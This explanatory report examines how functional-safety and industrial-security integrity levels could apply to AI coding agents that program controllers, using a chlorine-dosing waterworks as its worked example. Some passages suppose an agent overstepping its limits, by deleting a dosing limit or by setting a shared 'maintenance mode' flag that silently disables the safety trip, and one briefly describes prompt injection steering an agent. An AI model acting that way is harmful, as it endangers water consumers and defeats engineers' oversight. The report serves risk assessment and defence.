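# Assigning integrity levels to AI coding agents in critical infrastructure

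## Where do coding agents touch industrial control systems?

An integrity level is a grade that sets how far people must be able to trust a function, system or tool before an industrial plant depends on it. Chemical works, power stations and waterworks have used these grades for decades, chiefly for equipment that shuts a process down before it hurts someone, and more recently for defences against hackers. In the past few years, makers of industrial controllers have begun to sell AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, test and configure the software that runs pumps, valves and breakers. Standards bodies drew up the main grading scales before such agents existed. Whether the scales can cover an agent depends first on what the agent can access inside a plant.

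### A plant that doses chlorine

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. For example, a waterworks may disinfect drinking water with sodium hypochlorite, a chlorine solution. A flow meter measures the incoming water, a pump with a variable-speed drive injects the solution, and an analyser further down the pipe measures how much chlorine remains. If the plant aims to add 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre at a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, it needs 2,000 grams of chlorine an hour. With 120 grams of chlorine in each litre of solution, the pump has to deliver about 16.7 litres an hour. If the flow then drops by half and the pump keeps its speed, the dose doubles to 4 milligrams per litre. Too little chlorine leaves live pathogens in the water, and too much makes the water harmful to drink.

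A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, adjusts the pump. It repeats a loop called the scan cycle, usually many times a second. In each scan, it copies its sensor readings into memory, runs its program from top to bottom on those copies, and writes the results to its outputs. A programming mistake therefore recurs on every scan in which its conditions hold, whereas a worn relay fails at an unpredictable time. When two pieces of code set the same output, the later one normally takes effect, because only the final value reaches the pump. So someone who adds code at the end can override an earlier limit, even though the code for that limit is correct and unchanged.

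The PLC and the screens on which operators watch the process and change its settings form the basic process control system (BPCS), which runs the plant from day to day. A separate safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own chlorine analyser, logic and shut-off valve on the dosing line, and closes the valve when chlorine passes a fixed limit. This protective action against one hazardous event is a safety function. Its grade, the safety integrity level (SIL), reflects how much risk it must remove. Designers keep the SIS separate because a BPCS fault is one of the more likely causes of an overdose and should not also disable the protection. Many small waterworks use simpler hard-wired trips instead. The example plant has a full SIS to show the large difference between an agent that can edit only the BPCS and one that can edit both systems.

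Plants commonly arrange their networks in layers based on the Purdue model, a scheme from the 1990s. Level 0 holds the sensors, the pump and the valve, and Level 1 holds the PLCs. Level 2 holds the operators' screens and, in many plants, the engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to write PLC programs and load them into the controllers. Level 3 serves the whole site, for instance with a database of past measurements. Office and corporate networks occupy Levels 4 and 5, normally behind a buffer zone. The layers are meant to prevent anything on the internet from connecting directly to a PLC. A coding agent usually enters at the engineering workstation, which has a legitimate path down to every controller it programs. If the language model runs in a supplier's cloud, the workstation also needs a path up through the layers and out of the plant network.

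### Between a compiler and a colleague

Engineers have long used compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions by fixed rules. The same compiler version should give the same result for the same settings and input, so a tester can study that version for as long as it stays in use. A chatbot is a language model that answers in text, and a person decides what to do with the text. A coding agent runs a language model in a loop with tools. The model proposes a step, such as opening a block of code, editing it or running the compiler. A tool carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes another. This continues until the task is finished or a limit stops it.

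An engineer who asks an agent twice for the same dosing block may get two different blocks. The supplier can also change the underlying model without renaming the product. A diagram in *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026), a slide deck from the German automation company Siemens, shows one such product, in which an orchestrator passes requests between the engineer, a set of specific features, a searchable data store and more than one large language model.

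What an agent can do to the water depends on where its loop ends. Four kinds of contact are worth telling apart.

| Contact | At the water plant | What still stands between the agent and the water |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agent explains why the dosing pump will not start | An engineer has to accept the explanation and act on it |
| Offline work | The agent writes or tests a new dosing block in the project files | An engineer reviews the block and loads it into the PLC |
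| Configuration and deployment | The agent changes the speed limit in the pump's drive, or loads the new block | Checks in the engineering software and the controller, then the SIS |
| Live command | The agent raises the chlorine target while the plant runs | Limits in the PLC program, then the SIS |

Each row of the table brings the agent closer to the process, but the possible harm does not increase in the same order. A live command changes one setting, and a limit in the PLC program may catch it. A faulty block written offline can remove that limit, and if the reviewer misses the fault, it may stay in the controller for years until a drop in flow exposes it. Advice can also cause harm if a tired engineer bypasses an interlock because the agent named it as the cause of a stoppage.

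### What Siemens' agent can read and change

Siemens put its Eigen Engineering Agent on general sale on 20 April 2026. According to Siemens' *How generative AI transforms automation engineering*, the agent carries out its actions directly within TIA Portal, the software Siemens' customers use to program PLCs, design operator screens and configure devices. Siemens (2026) described the launch as a move from AI that makes suggestions to AI that completes work. With an earlier product, Engineering Copilot TIA, engineers themselves pasted the generated code into TIA Portal, adapted it, compiled it and downloaded it to the PLC after a review, according to Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot*, a page on an automation engineering website. Eigen appears to be the successor, since the old product's web address now leads to Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent* page.

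Eigen reads the customer's whole project, including program blocks, data structures, parameters and the relationships between them. An engineer new to the waterworks could ask which blocks can stop the dosing pump and get an answer based on the program itself. Siemens reports that one builder of automotive production lines used such queries to cut the onboarding of new engineers from weeks to days.

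Siemens says its Eigen agent can write and adapt code in two PLC languages, Structured Control Language (SCL), which looks like ordinary programming text, and ladder logic, which looks like a wiring diagram. According to Siemens, it can also fix compile errors, generate test logic, change properties across many PLC objects at once, write drive parameters, and configure devices and networks. Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent* adds that it can delete and rename devices, assign network addresses, and write ladder logic from a process description in one PDF while following a style guide in another. Siemens has since announced that the agent can read electrical design files and build a complete project from a plain-language description of a machine. On 25 November 2026, Siemens launched a version for SIMATIC PCS 7, a control system for continuous processes such as chemicals and oil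 and gas. This version, which comes closest to the dosing plant, explains and checks existing control logic and builds new control modules from engineering data.

A single session can move from one kind of contact to another. Antomatix built a small conveyor project with a hidden fault that let the motor run only if the start and stop signals were both on. The tester told Eigen that the motor would not start, asked for the cause and forbade any change. The tester allowed the agent to edit the program only after the diagnosis. One further sentence from the user thus moved the session from advice to offline work, with no change to the product. The article describes the tasks but leaves the outcomes to a video, so it shows what people ask of the agent but gives little evidence of how well the agent performs.

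Siemens piloted Eigen with more than 100 companies in 19 countries and claims execution two to five times faster than manual work, up to 80 percent higher solution quality and 50 percent greater engineering efficiency. The launch release does not define solution quality or explain how Siemens measured it. A waterworks cannot use these figures to estimate how often a dosing block would be wrong or how serious the errors would be.

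### What a person must approve

Siemens places the human check at the end of the agent's work. Eigen breaks a task into steps, evaluates its own results and iterates until the work is, according to the launch release, "ready for review". For SCL code, Siemens shows the user reviewing the code and then importing it into the project. *Automation made easy with AI-assisted engineering*, Siemens' account of a pilot at the Chinese equipment maker CASMT, states that engineers "remain fully responsible for validation and optimization". These sources do not establish that a person approves each edit before it enters the project, and it would be hard to review each edit carefully in a bulk change across hundreds of objects.

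The quality of the review depends on how well the reviewer knows the programming language. According to Antomatix, Siemens states that it cannot guarantee fully correct PLC code and that engineers must check the results. Yet the slides for the earlier copilot advertised it with the line "No need to be proficient in SCL". The person checking the code may therefore not read SCL well enough to notice that the flow correction is missing. The agent's generated tests help only partly, because an agent that has misunderstood the dosing requirement can repeat the mistake in its tests.

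Siemens' published list of Eigen's features does not include loading a program into a running controller, which is a separate step from editing the project, so the engineer presumably still does it. A related limit is that TIA Portal Openness, the interface through which other software can operate TIA Portal, can read the attributes of an online device but cannot write them, according to Siemens' *Readme*. Siemens' descriptions of Eigen do not mention whether the agent works through Openness, so this limit may or may not apply to it.

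### Are fail-safe programs off limits?

For the example plant, the most important question about Eigen is whether it can access the program that closes the shut-off valve. Siemens' product page and launch release for the agent do not mention fail-safe programs, so a plant can rely only on protection from the engineering software and the controllers.

The basic process control system (BPCS) and the safety instrumented system (SIS) can be less separate than textbooks suggest. Siemens' *Programming Guideline for S7-1200/1500* (2018) explains that a standard program and a safety program can share one fail-safe controller, and that engineers write both in TIA Portal, with an extra software package for the safety program. A plant may still buy separate hardware for its SIS. If it does not, the BPCS and SIS are separated only within a single controller and project, and the agent connects to that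 project.

A password protects the safety program in Siemens' TIA Portal. According to the Siemens instructions in ManualsLib's *Configuring Fail-Safe Controllers*, a logged-in engineer ends this access by logging out of the safety administration, deleting the access rights and closing TIA Portal. If the engineer skips those steps, the safety program stays open, and Siemens' descriptions of Eigen do not explain whether an agent in the same session would share the access. The engineering software of the German company Phoenix Contact also requires a password to edit safety code, but not to view it, according to PLCnext Engineer's *Safety-Related Area*. An agent without the password might therefore still read the shutdown logic and advise on it.

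Safety programs often exchange data with the standard program through shared data blocks, which the safety password does not cover, according to the same Siemens instructions. Suppose the chlorine shutdown reads a "maintenance mode" flag from one of these blocks. An agent confined to the standard program could add code that sets the flag at the wrong time, which would disable the shutdown without changing the safety program its engineers had approved. If the agent altered the block's structure, someone would have to recompile the safety program, which would at least give them a chance to review the change. Siemens advises programmers to define a fixed interface between the two programs that nobody has to change in ordinary work. This advice is considerably more important when an agent works on the project.

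### Other vendors, other mixtures

Beckhoff, another German controller maker, requires approval earlier. Engineers using its TwinCAT CoAgent for Engineering review and approve every AI-generated result before it takes effect, according to Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* (2026). The customer chooses a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic, or one that runs locally at a site with no outside connection. Local hosting removes the cloud link that is so hard to place in the Purdue layers. Because customers choose the model, two waterworks with the same licence may run agents of quite different ability. Beckhoff claims productivity gains of 20 to 30 percent, based on internal tests and pilots.

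A sister product, CoAgent for Operations, supports running machines rather than engineering work. It monitors process values and log files, detects deviations and proposes actions to service staff, so its role is still advisory. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations* describes the module as usable now, though the company's June 2026 release called it upcoming. In Beckhoff's demonstration video *Physical AI with TwinCAT CoAgent for Operations* (2025), an agent turns spoken commands into the movements of an industrial robot. The robot, which also plays chess, is very different from a chemical process, but the agent commands it live under the same product name as the diagnostic assistant.

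At the American company Rockwell Automation, agents touch control systems between writing code and deploying it. *Rockwell Automation's FactoryTalk Design Studio Adds Generative AI Copilot*, in OEM Magazine, describes how a user can tell the chat panel to allocate new code to a particular controller, and the software adds it to that controller's default task. In April 2026, the company announced a demonstration in which agents produce a controller project and test it against a digital twin, a simulated copy of the equipment, before anyone installs hardware (Rockwell Automation, 2026). *Schneider Electric, Microsoft industrial automation AI* (Payne, 2026) reports that Schneider Electric of France also has its agents validate control logic in simulation before deployment. Schneider Electric (2026) claims that its copilot cuts engineering time by up to half and that production changes that once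 took weeks now take hours. For a dosing plant, simulation is a useful check if someone has thought to include a case where the flow drops by half.

Plants let agents do less than product launches suggest. Roy Krans and Dan Idzikowski, who work for a company that builds control systems, judge in *Agentic AI in OT* (2026) that most industrial agents so far only monitor equipment and notify people. They consider an agent that rewrites control logic in real time without a human a longer-term prospect. They also warn that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often with no rules for how those tools may interact with critical systems. An inventory of official vendor products would miss that use.

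### What a level could attach to

If a plant manager gave a coding agent a single grade, much as a safety engineer might judge whether a compiler is fit for use, that grade would have to suit every task the agent does and still hold when its language model changes. The same agent may translate a label on an operator's screen in the morning and rewrite the dosing calculation in the afternoon, and it may run on a different model by the end of the month.

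The integrity level could instead apply to the output. A dosing block would then have to meet the same requirement whether a person or an agent wrote it, and reviews, tests and simulations would have to show that it does before it reaches the PLC. This works only to the extent that those checks can find the faults agents make.

The established scales mostly start from what needs protection. A SIL belongs to a safety function such as the chlorine shutdown, while a security level (SL) is set for part of the plant's control network or a component in it and describes how capable an attacker the equipment must resist. On that approach, the demands on an agent would depend on the most critical function it can affect, and someone would have to trace how far its edits reach, including through shared data blocks. Using either scale therefore requires deciding whether a level should attach to the agent,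 to its output, or to the function the agent can affect.

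## How does functional safety turn a consequence into a required level?

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed, such as a valve that must close when the chlorine reading climbs too high. Engineers grade such equipment using two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 is the general standard. According to The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, it is now used mainly to develop products such as PLCs and process instruments. IEC 61511 adapts the same principles to process plants. The waterworks would therefore buy a safety controller that meets IEC 61508 and design its chlorine shutdown under IEC 61511.

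Both standards derive the level from a calculation about harm. Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004) describe the steps in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*. Engineers estimate how often the process and its ordinary controls would cause an accident, decide how often they could tolerate one, and calculate the gap. They then work out how much of the gap other protections already close. The SIS must close the rest, and the size of that remainder determines the SIL.

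### From a hazard to a tolerable frequency

Plants often begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Bhole, Sauter and colleagues (2025), in *Why to Fail Fast and Often*, describe it as a structured review in which people from several disciplines examine a process one part at a time and ask how each part could deviate from its design. On the dosing line, one deviation is too much chlorine. Suppose the control loop fails and leaves the pump at full speed, 100 litres an hour, at night, when only 500 cubic metres of water an hour pass through the plant. The dose rises to 24 milligrams per litre, twelve times the intended dose. The team records the possible causes, including human errors, and the consequences. Under IEC 61511, whose 2003 edition India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), the team must also consider start-up, maintenance and other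 unusual conditions.

The best way to deal with a hazard is to design the process so that the hazard cannot occur. A pump that delivers at most 20 litres an hour would still cover the plant's normal need of 16.7 litres, and at the night-time flow it could not raise the dose above 4.8 milligrams per litre, whatever speed the program set. The limit would hold whether a careless programmer, a hacker or a coding agent was responsible for that speed. This example assumes, however, that the plant needs the larger pump to disinfect pipes after repairs, so the hazard remains.

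The next step is to decide what frequency is tolerable. IEC 61508 does not specify how much integrity any particular application needs, according to IEC guidance reprinted in Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change*. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American version of these standards since 1994, says the United States sets no numerical limit and leaves the judgement to operating companies. British practice is more explicit. After an overfilled petrol tank exploded at the Buncefield depot in 2005, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gave operators a table of frequencies and deaths. Under it, an accident that would kill one person, with a frequency between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years, is tolerable only if the operator has reduced the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

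Suppose the waterworks judges that the overdose could kill one vulnerable customer and sets a tolerable frequency of 5×10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 20,000 years. This is within the British band. However, the British table covers fuel depots, and a water company with thousands of customers might well choose a stricter figure.

### Four levels and two yardsticks

Some safety functions wait for years and then have to work once, while others work all the time. Foord and colleagues give the examples of a car's airbag and its steering. For a function that waits, the useful measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. For a function in frequent or constant use, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour, because a failure leads more or less directly to an accident. The standards put the boundary between the two kinds at about one demand a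 year.

| SIL | Low demand: PFD | Risk reduction factor (1 ÷ PFD) | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A low-demand function at SIL 2 has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at least 1 in 1,000 but less than 1 in 100. A PFD of exactly 1 in 100 counts as SIL 1, because each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper limit.

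High levels are rare in process plants. Engineers assessed 300 functions on an offshore gas platform that Foord and colleagues considered fairly typical. Of these, 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. IEC 61511 directs plants to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, since such performance is hard to achieve and harder to maintain for decades, so a study that ends in SIL 4 is usually a reason to change the process. According to Kenexis, the standard's 2016 edition also adds requirements whenever a plant relies on instruments and controls of any sort to reduce a risk by a factor of 10,000 or more.

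### Risk graphs and layers of protection

IEC 61511 offers several ways to derive the level from the tolerable frequency. A risk graph is a decision tree with four questions: how bad the harm would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could escape it, and how often the event would occur without the safety function. The answers lead through the branches to a SIL. At the waterworks, the team would probably argue over the escape question, since many customers would smell the chlorine and stop drinking but some would not. Foord and colleagues rate risk graphs highly for screening many functions quickly. They add that each company has to calibrate the graph to its own risk criteria, and that the method is too coarse for accidents that could kill many people.

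Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) replaces the branches with multiplication. Two of its originators look back on the method in Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, and estimate that engineers have by now performed several million of these analyses. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and lists every protection that could stop it from leading to the consequence. The accident happens only if the cause occurs and every protection fails, so the analyst multiplies the frequency of the cause by the PFD of each layer. The analyst then repeats this for the other causes of the same accident, adds up the results and compares the total with the tolerable frequency. If the total is too high, a safety function has to make up the difference:

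required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency of the accident without the safety function

Multiplying the layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) is valid only if the layers fail independently. Two independent layers, each with a PFD of 0.01, would fail together once in 10,000 demands. If both rely on one sensor with a PFD of 0.005, they fail together at least once in 200 demands, which is fifty times as often. British guidance therefore requires each layer to be independent of the initiating cause and of every other layer. Each layer must also be effective by itself, and the plant must be able to check that it still works.

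An effective layer needs a way to detect the problem, decide what to do, and act in time. A high-chlorine alarm is therefore only part of a layer. At the waterworks, the full layer consists of a separate analyser, a hard-wired alarm panel, an operator who understands the alarm, and a switch that cuts power to the pump. The operator must also have enough time to reach the switch before the overdosed water leaves the site.

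### The chlorine trip, worked through

The waterworks can now calculate the required level for its chlorine shutdown, which engineers call a trip. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The dosing loop fails and overdoses | 0.1 times a year |
| The independent alarm and operator fail to stop it | PFD 0.1 |
| Overdose that only the trip can stop | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year |
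| Tolerable frequency | 5×10⁻⁵ a year |
| Required PFD of the trip | 5×10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.01 = 5×10⁻³ |
| Required level | SIL 2 (a risk reduction factor of 200) |

The trip may fail at most once in 200 demands. The designer needs this number as well as the level, because SIL 2 covers a tenfold range of failure probabilities. A trip with a PFD of 9×10⁻³ is also SIL 2, yet it would let through 9×10⁻⁵ overdoses a year, nearly twice the tolerable frequency.

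The result also depends heavily on what the team counts. If the plant had no alarm, the trip would need a PFD of 5×10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. A tolerable frequency ten times lower would have the same effect. The original case could also have a second cause, such as an operator typing in the wrong chlorine target once in 20 years. If a different team answers the alarm, the alarm stops nine in ten of these errors too, and the trip needs a PFD of about 3.3×10⁻³, still SIL 2. But Bridges and colleagues warn that a plant cannot count the same work group twice in one scenario, since a shift that made the mistake may also misread the alarm. Without credit for the alarm against this error, overdoses would reach the trip 0.06 times a year. The trip would then need a PFD of about 8.3×10⁻⁴, or SIL 3, even with the same chlorine, pump and valve. An agent that can edit the dosing program would be added to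 this calculation as another possible cause.

### How far to trust the arithmetic

Bridges and colleagues, who originated LOPA, regard it as accurate to an order of magnitude but criticise how companies use it. In their experience, analysts often pick failure values from a list and never verify that their own equipment performs that well. For example, several companies found that their pressure relief valves, which open when a vessel is over-pressurised, failed on demand with a probability of 0.001 to 0.02. They also found that in 1 to 4 percent of cases somebody had mistakenly left a valve shut upstream or downstream of the relief valve, even though a tag marked it as sealed open. This error could therefore disable the protection more often than a fault in the relief valve itself. Bridges and colleagues have also seen analysts "cook" a result that came out too high by adding factors such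 as the chance that nobody is near the accident.

Mistakes about the consequence can distort the result even more. Before Buncefield, an analyst would probably have expected a spilled-petrol fire and perhaps one death at the depot. Instead, an explosion set fire to 20 large tanks, injured 43 people and cost around £1 billion. It happened early on a Sunday, and on a working day it could have killed many people. Careful multiplication would not have corrected for assuming the wrong accident. The same applies to the waterworks if the estimate of one death is too low.

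### What an ordinary control system may claim

The calculation treats the ordinary control system, or basic process control system (BPCS), as a cause of accidents. The BPCS can also act as a protection, for instance by slowing the pump when a separate reading climbs. Most plants do not design it as a safety system, so IEC 61511 limits how reliable the calculation can assume it to be in either role.

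When the BPCS is the cause, a team may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 0.09 failures, which most companies round up to 0.1. The dosing loop in the example therefore has the lowest failure rate that common practice allows. The hourly limit is also the upper limit of SIL 1 in the table for continuous operation. A team that claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 control loop, and would have to design, document and maintain it as one.

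Marszal concedes that engineers complain about this limit in almost every LOPA meeting, and that they have a point. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would average ten dangerous failures a year, far more than most plants see. He defends the figure mainly because it has to cover failures caused by people as well as by hardware. Plants often let staff change ordinary control loops without a formal change procedure, and someone may leave a loop in manual mode. The figure looks pessimistic for worn parts, but part of the margin is meant to cover poorly controlled changes, and a coding agent could make many more of those.

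Under the 2016 edition, as Marszal reads it out in another episode of the Kenexis podcast, a BPCS protection layer can reduce risk by a factor of at most 10, which means a PFD no better than 0.1. The 2003 edition required a factor below 10. A team can count only one BPCS layer if a BPCS failure is the cause, and at most two if the cause lies elsewhere. Marszal's own fault-tree analyses support this limit. Two functions that share only a central processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but the shared parts keep them from reaching 1,000.

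Deciding whether two functions are independent enough takes some judgement. The 2016 edition suggests that engineers look at processors, input and output cards, field devices, program databases and engineering tools. The last two matter for coding agents. Suppose the waterworks had built its alarm in the BPCS instead of wiring it to a separate panel. If one agent edited both the dosing logic and the alarm logic in the same session, a single misunderstanding could disable both, even with separate analysers and cards.

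A similar rule protects the trip itself. According to a note in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the safety functions are adequately independent only if programming access to the other software cannot cause them to fail dangerously. The "maintenance mode" flag in the shared data block would fail that test. If hardware or software in the SIS can harm a safety function, the standard also requires the plant to treat it as part of the safety system, at the highest SIL involved.

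### Worn valves and wrong programs

The PFD in these calculations comes mostly from random hardware failures, such as a stuck valve or a burnt-out sensor. Engineers can estimate how often these happen across many similar devices. Because such a failure may stay hidden until the next test, the test interval matters as much as the failure rate. Foord and colleagues give the simplest formula:

PFD = λT ÷ 2

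Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a hidden failure has, on average, lasted half the interval when a test reveals it. If all the parts of the chlorine trip together fail dangerously once in 100 years and the plant tests them every year, the PFD is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5×10⁻³, which just meets the trip's requirement. If the plant extends the interval to two years, the PFD rises to 10⁻² and the same equipment drops to SIL 1.

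A systematic failure results from a fault in a specification, design or procedure, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. Suppose a programmer misplaces a decimal point and sets the trip limit at 40 milligrams per litre instead of 4.0. The 24-milligram overdose will never activate the trip. A yearly test will miss the fault if the tester works from the same wrong document. Replacing the controller will not help, because an engineer will load the same program into the new one. A second controller running that program in parallel will fail in the same way at the same moment. The formula contains no λ for this fault because nothing has worn out.

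Procedures also cause systematic failures. Bridges and colleagues object that the usual SIL calculation counts only the instruments and omits human errors, such as leaving a trip in bypass or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. They think these errors can reduce a calculated SIL 3 to SIL 1 in the plant. If staff at the waterworks leave the chlorine trip bypassed for 1 percent of the year, less than four days, its PFD rises from 0.005 to about 0.015, which lowers the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

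### Grading the method instead of the failures

Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 addresses its faults through the development process. It rates systematic capability (SC) on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4. PR electronics' *SIL Part 3*, a page from a maker of instrument electronics, defines SC as the confidence that an element's protection against systematic faults meets the requirements of a given SIL. A safety function must meet the SC requirement as well as two hardware requirements, one for failure probability and one for architecture, such as whether it has spare channels, so a low PFD does not make up for poor software development.

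To reach a higher SC, developers apply more demanding methods. Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists techniques in tables, with a recommendation for each one at every SIL. For instance, it recommends at SIL 1 that tests run every statement in the program, and highly recommends this from SIL 2 upwards. From SIL 3, it highly recommends that the tests also take every branch, both when a condition holds and when it does not. Other tables cover specification, design, reviews and later changes. A plant that programs a certified safety controller in a restricted language such as ladder logic can instead follow the software requirements in IEC 61511, which also call for more careful work, and more evidence of it, at stricter levels.

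Critics have long objected that completing the activities listed for SIL 2 does not show that software meets the numerical failure target for SIL 2. Two teams could carry out the same activities and leave different faults behind. Even an exact count of the faults would not give a failure rate, because the rate also depends on how often the plant meets the conditions that trigger them. A missing flow correction, for example, does no harm until the flow drops. IEC 61511 acknowledges part of this in a note to its SIL tables, which states that many systematic causes of failure can be assessed only qualitatively.

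One answer is that SC is meant to measure confidence rather than a failure rate. It is also hard to see what could replace it in the worked example, where the trip faces a real demand only about once a century, so operating experience will not show how often the software fails. More thorough reviews and tests should still leave fewer faults. This argument supports the ranking reasonably well but the numbers less so, because the waterworks calculates its 5×10⁻³ from hardware and assumes that good methods have made the software's contribution small enough to ignore.

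That assumption is less certain for coding agents. Engineers accept the graded methods partly because they have decades of experience with how human programmers go wrong and which reviews catch their mistakes. A plant could put an agent's code through the same steps and produce the same documents. Engineers would still need to measure whether those steps catch an agent's mistakes equally well, because the SC scale does not show this.

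### Why "a SIL 2 agent" has no direct meaning

IEC 61508 defines a SIL as a requirement on a safety function. The definition, as reproduced by the OPC Foundation, an industrial communications body, includes a note that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". Suppliers nonetheless advertise SIL 2 sensors and SIL 3 controllers. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains that such a label properly means the device can support safety functions up to that level. For example, a plant with a SIL 3 controller does not have a SIL 3 shutdown function if nobody tests the valve connected to it.

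The same equipment can achieve two levels at once, so its SIL has to be stated for a specific hazard. Foord and colleagues give the example of a function that fails on average once in 50 years and protects against two hazards. One hazard arises 25 times a year, so the function counts as high-demand and reaches SIL 1. The other arises once in ten years. Because the frequent demands also serve as tests, a hidden failure never lasts long, and the probability of failure on demand against the rare hazard is 4×10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3.

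A coding agent has no probability of failure on demand, because nobody calls on it during an overdose, though it may have written some of the trip's logic months earlier. Systematic capability (SC) fits little better, since it grades an element of the safety system and the agent stays outside that system. IEC 61508 has separate tool classes, T1 to T3, for software that helps to develop a safety system but does not run in it. An AI model inside the trip itself would be a different case. Mary Ann Lundteigen, a professor who works on IEC 61511, expects this only in rare cases (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024, *AI and Functional safety*).

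People often confuse the safety integrity level (SIL) that a function requires with the systematic capability (SC) that an element has achieved. The third edition of Part 2 of IEC 61508 therefore clarifies the difference, according to IEC (2026). Voting on Part 2 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects the full edition in early 2027.

A waterworks can still specify that its chlorine trip needs SIL 2 with a PFD of at most 5×10⁻³. Anyone who changes the trip's program, with or without an agent, then has to use methods suitable for SIL 2. But an agent is more likely to work on the dosing loop, which has no SIL. The calculation assumes only that the loop will not overdose more than about once in ten years, and no graded method supports that assumption.

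## How does industrial security turn a threat into a required level?

Unlike functional safety, industrial security also sets graded requirements for the dosing loop, because an attacker can do harm through any equipment they can reach. The main standard is IEC 62443, which the IEC develops with the International Society of Automation (ISA). It has four security levels (SLs), each meant to protect against a more capable attacker than the level below it.

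### From a plant drawing to a checked level

Under Part 3-2 of the standard (IEC, 2020), the owner defines the system under consideration, divides it into zones and conduits, assesses the risk and sets a target level for each, and documents the resulting requirements. A zone is a group of assets with common security requirements. A conduit is a controlled path between zones, or from a zone to an outside network. The division is meant to keep an intruder in a weakly protected zone, such as the corporate office, from moving easily into the control room (*Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, 2026).

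The waterworks team must first decide where the system ends. If it leaves the supplier's cloud off the drawing, nobody will assess the path that carries project files to the agent's language model and proposals back. The team then considers the worst an attacker could do through each part of the plant. It already knows from the hazard study that one answer is the chlorine overdose. It judges who might attempt such attacks and by what route, then compares the risk with what the waterworks will tolerate.

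Part 3-3 of the standard lists technical requirements for each level. Designers use them first to specify the system and then to check the finished design (IEC, 2013). The standard distinguishes the target level of a zone (SL-T), the level a product can support (SL-C) and the level the installed system achieves (SL-A). A waterworks could buy a controller capable of SL 3 and still fall short because four engineers share one password. It could also keep an old chlorine analyser that cannot check who is connecting to it, provided that measures such as a locked cabinet and a firewall make up for the weakness and the designers document these compensating countermeasures.

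### Four levels of attacker

ISAGCA, a cybersecurity alliance set up by ISA, distinguishes the four levels by the attacker's intent, means, resources, skills and motivation.

| SL | Intent | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
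| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* says SL 1 covers human error and other actions without malice. SL 4, the highest level, is for attackers such as state-backed groups that can exploit flaws nobody else knows about. The survey's example is Industroyer, malware built to attack electricity grids.

A coding agent fits none of these rows well because the definitions pair stronger intent with greater skill. An agent that deletes a dosing limit by mistake has no hostile intent, which points to SL 1. Yet it has a valid login and can program a PLC, a skill the table lists only from SL 3. Prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction, can combine that skill with an outsider's intent.

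### Zones for the waterworks

Part 3-3 groups its requirements under seven headings, called foundational requirements. A zone can have a different level for each heading, because requiring the same level for all seven would often be excessive, as *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) points out. Engineers write the seven values as a vector, for example (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2). The targets below are illustrative.

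| Foundational requirement | What it covers | Engineering zone | Controller zone | SIS zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Who or what is connecting | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Use control | What each user may do | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| System integrity | Unauthorised changes to software and data | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | Who can read information | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | Which traffic may cross a boundary | 3 | 2 | 3 |
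| Timely response to events | Detecting, recording and responding to attacks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Resource availability | Continuing to work under attack or overload | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The engineering zone contains the workstation, the project files and the agent. Its vector is (3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1). The team chooses SL 3 for most of the access requirements because a quiet overdose takes someone who understands PLCs, while an attacker with generic skills would more likely stop the plant. Confidentiality gets SL 2 because an attacker could learn from the project files how the dosing works. The plant can run for days without the workstation, so its availability needs only SL 1. The controllers need SL 3 for availability because untreated water would soon reach customers if dosing stopped.

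Four conduits connect these zones to each other and to the outside:

- **Engineering to controllers.** New programs and drive parameters travel this way, so an agent's work also does.
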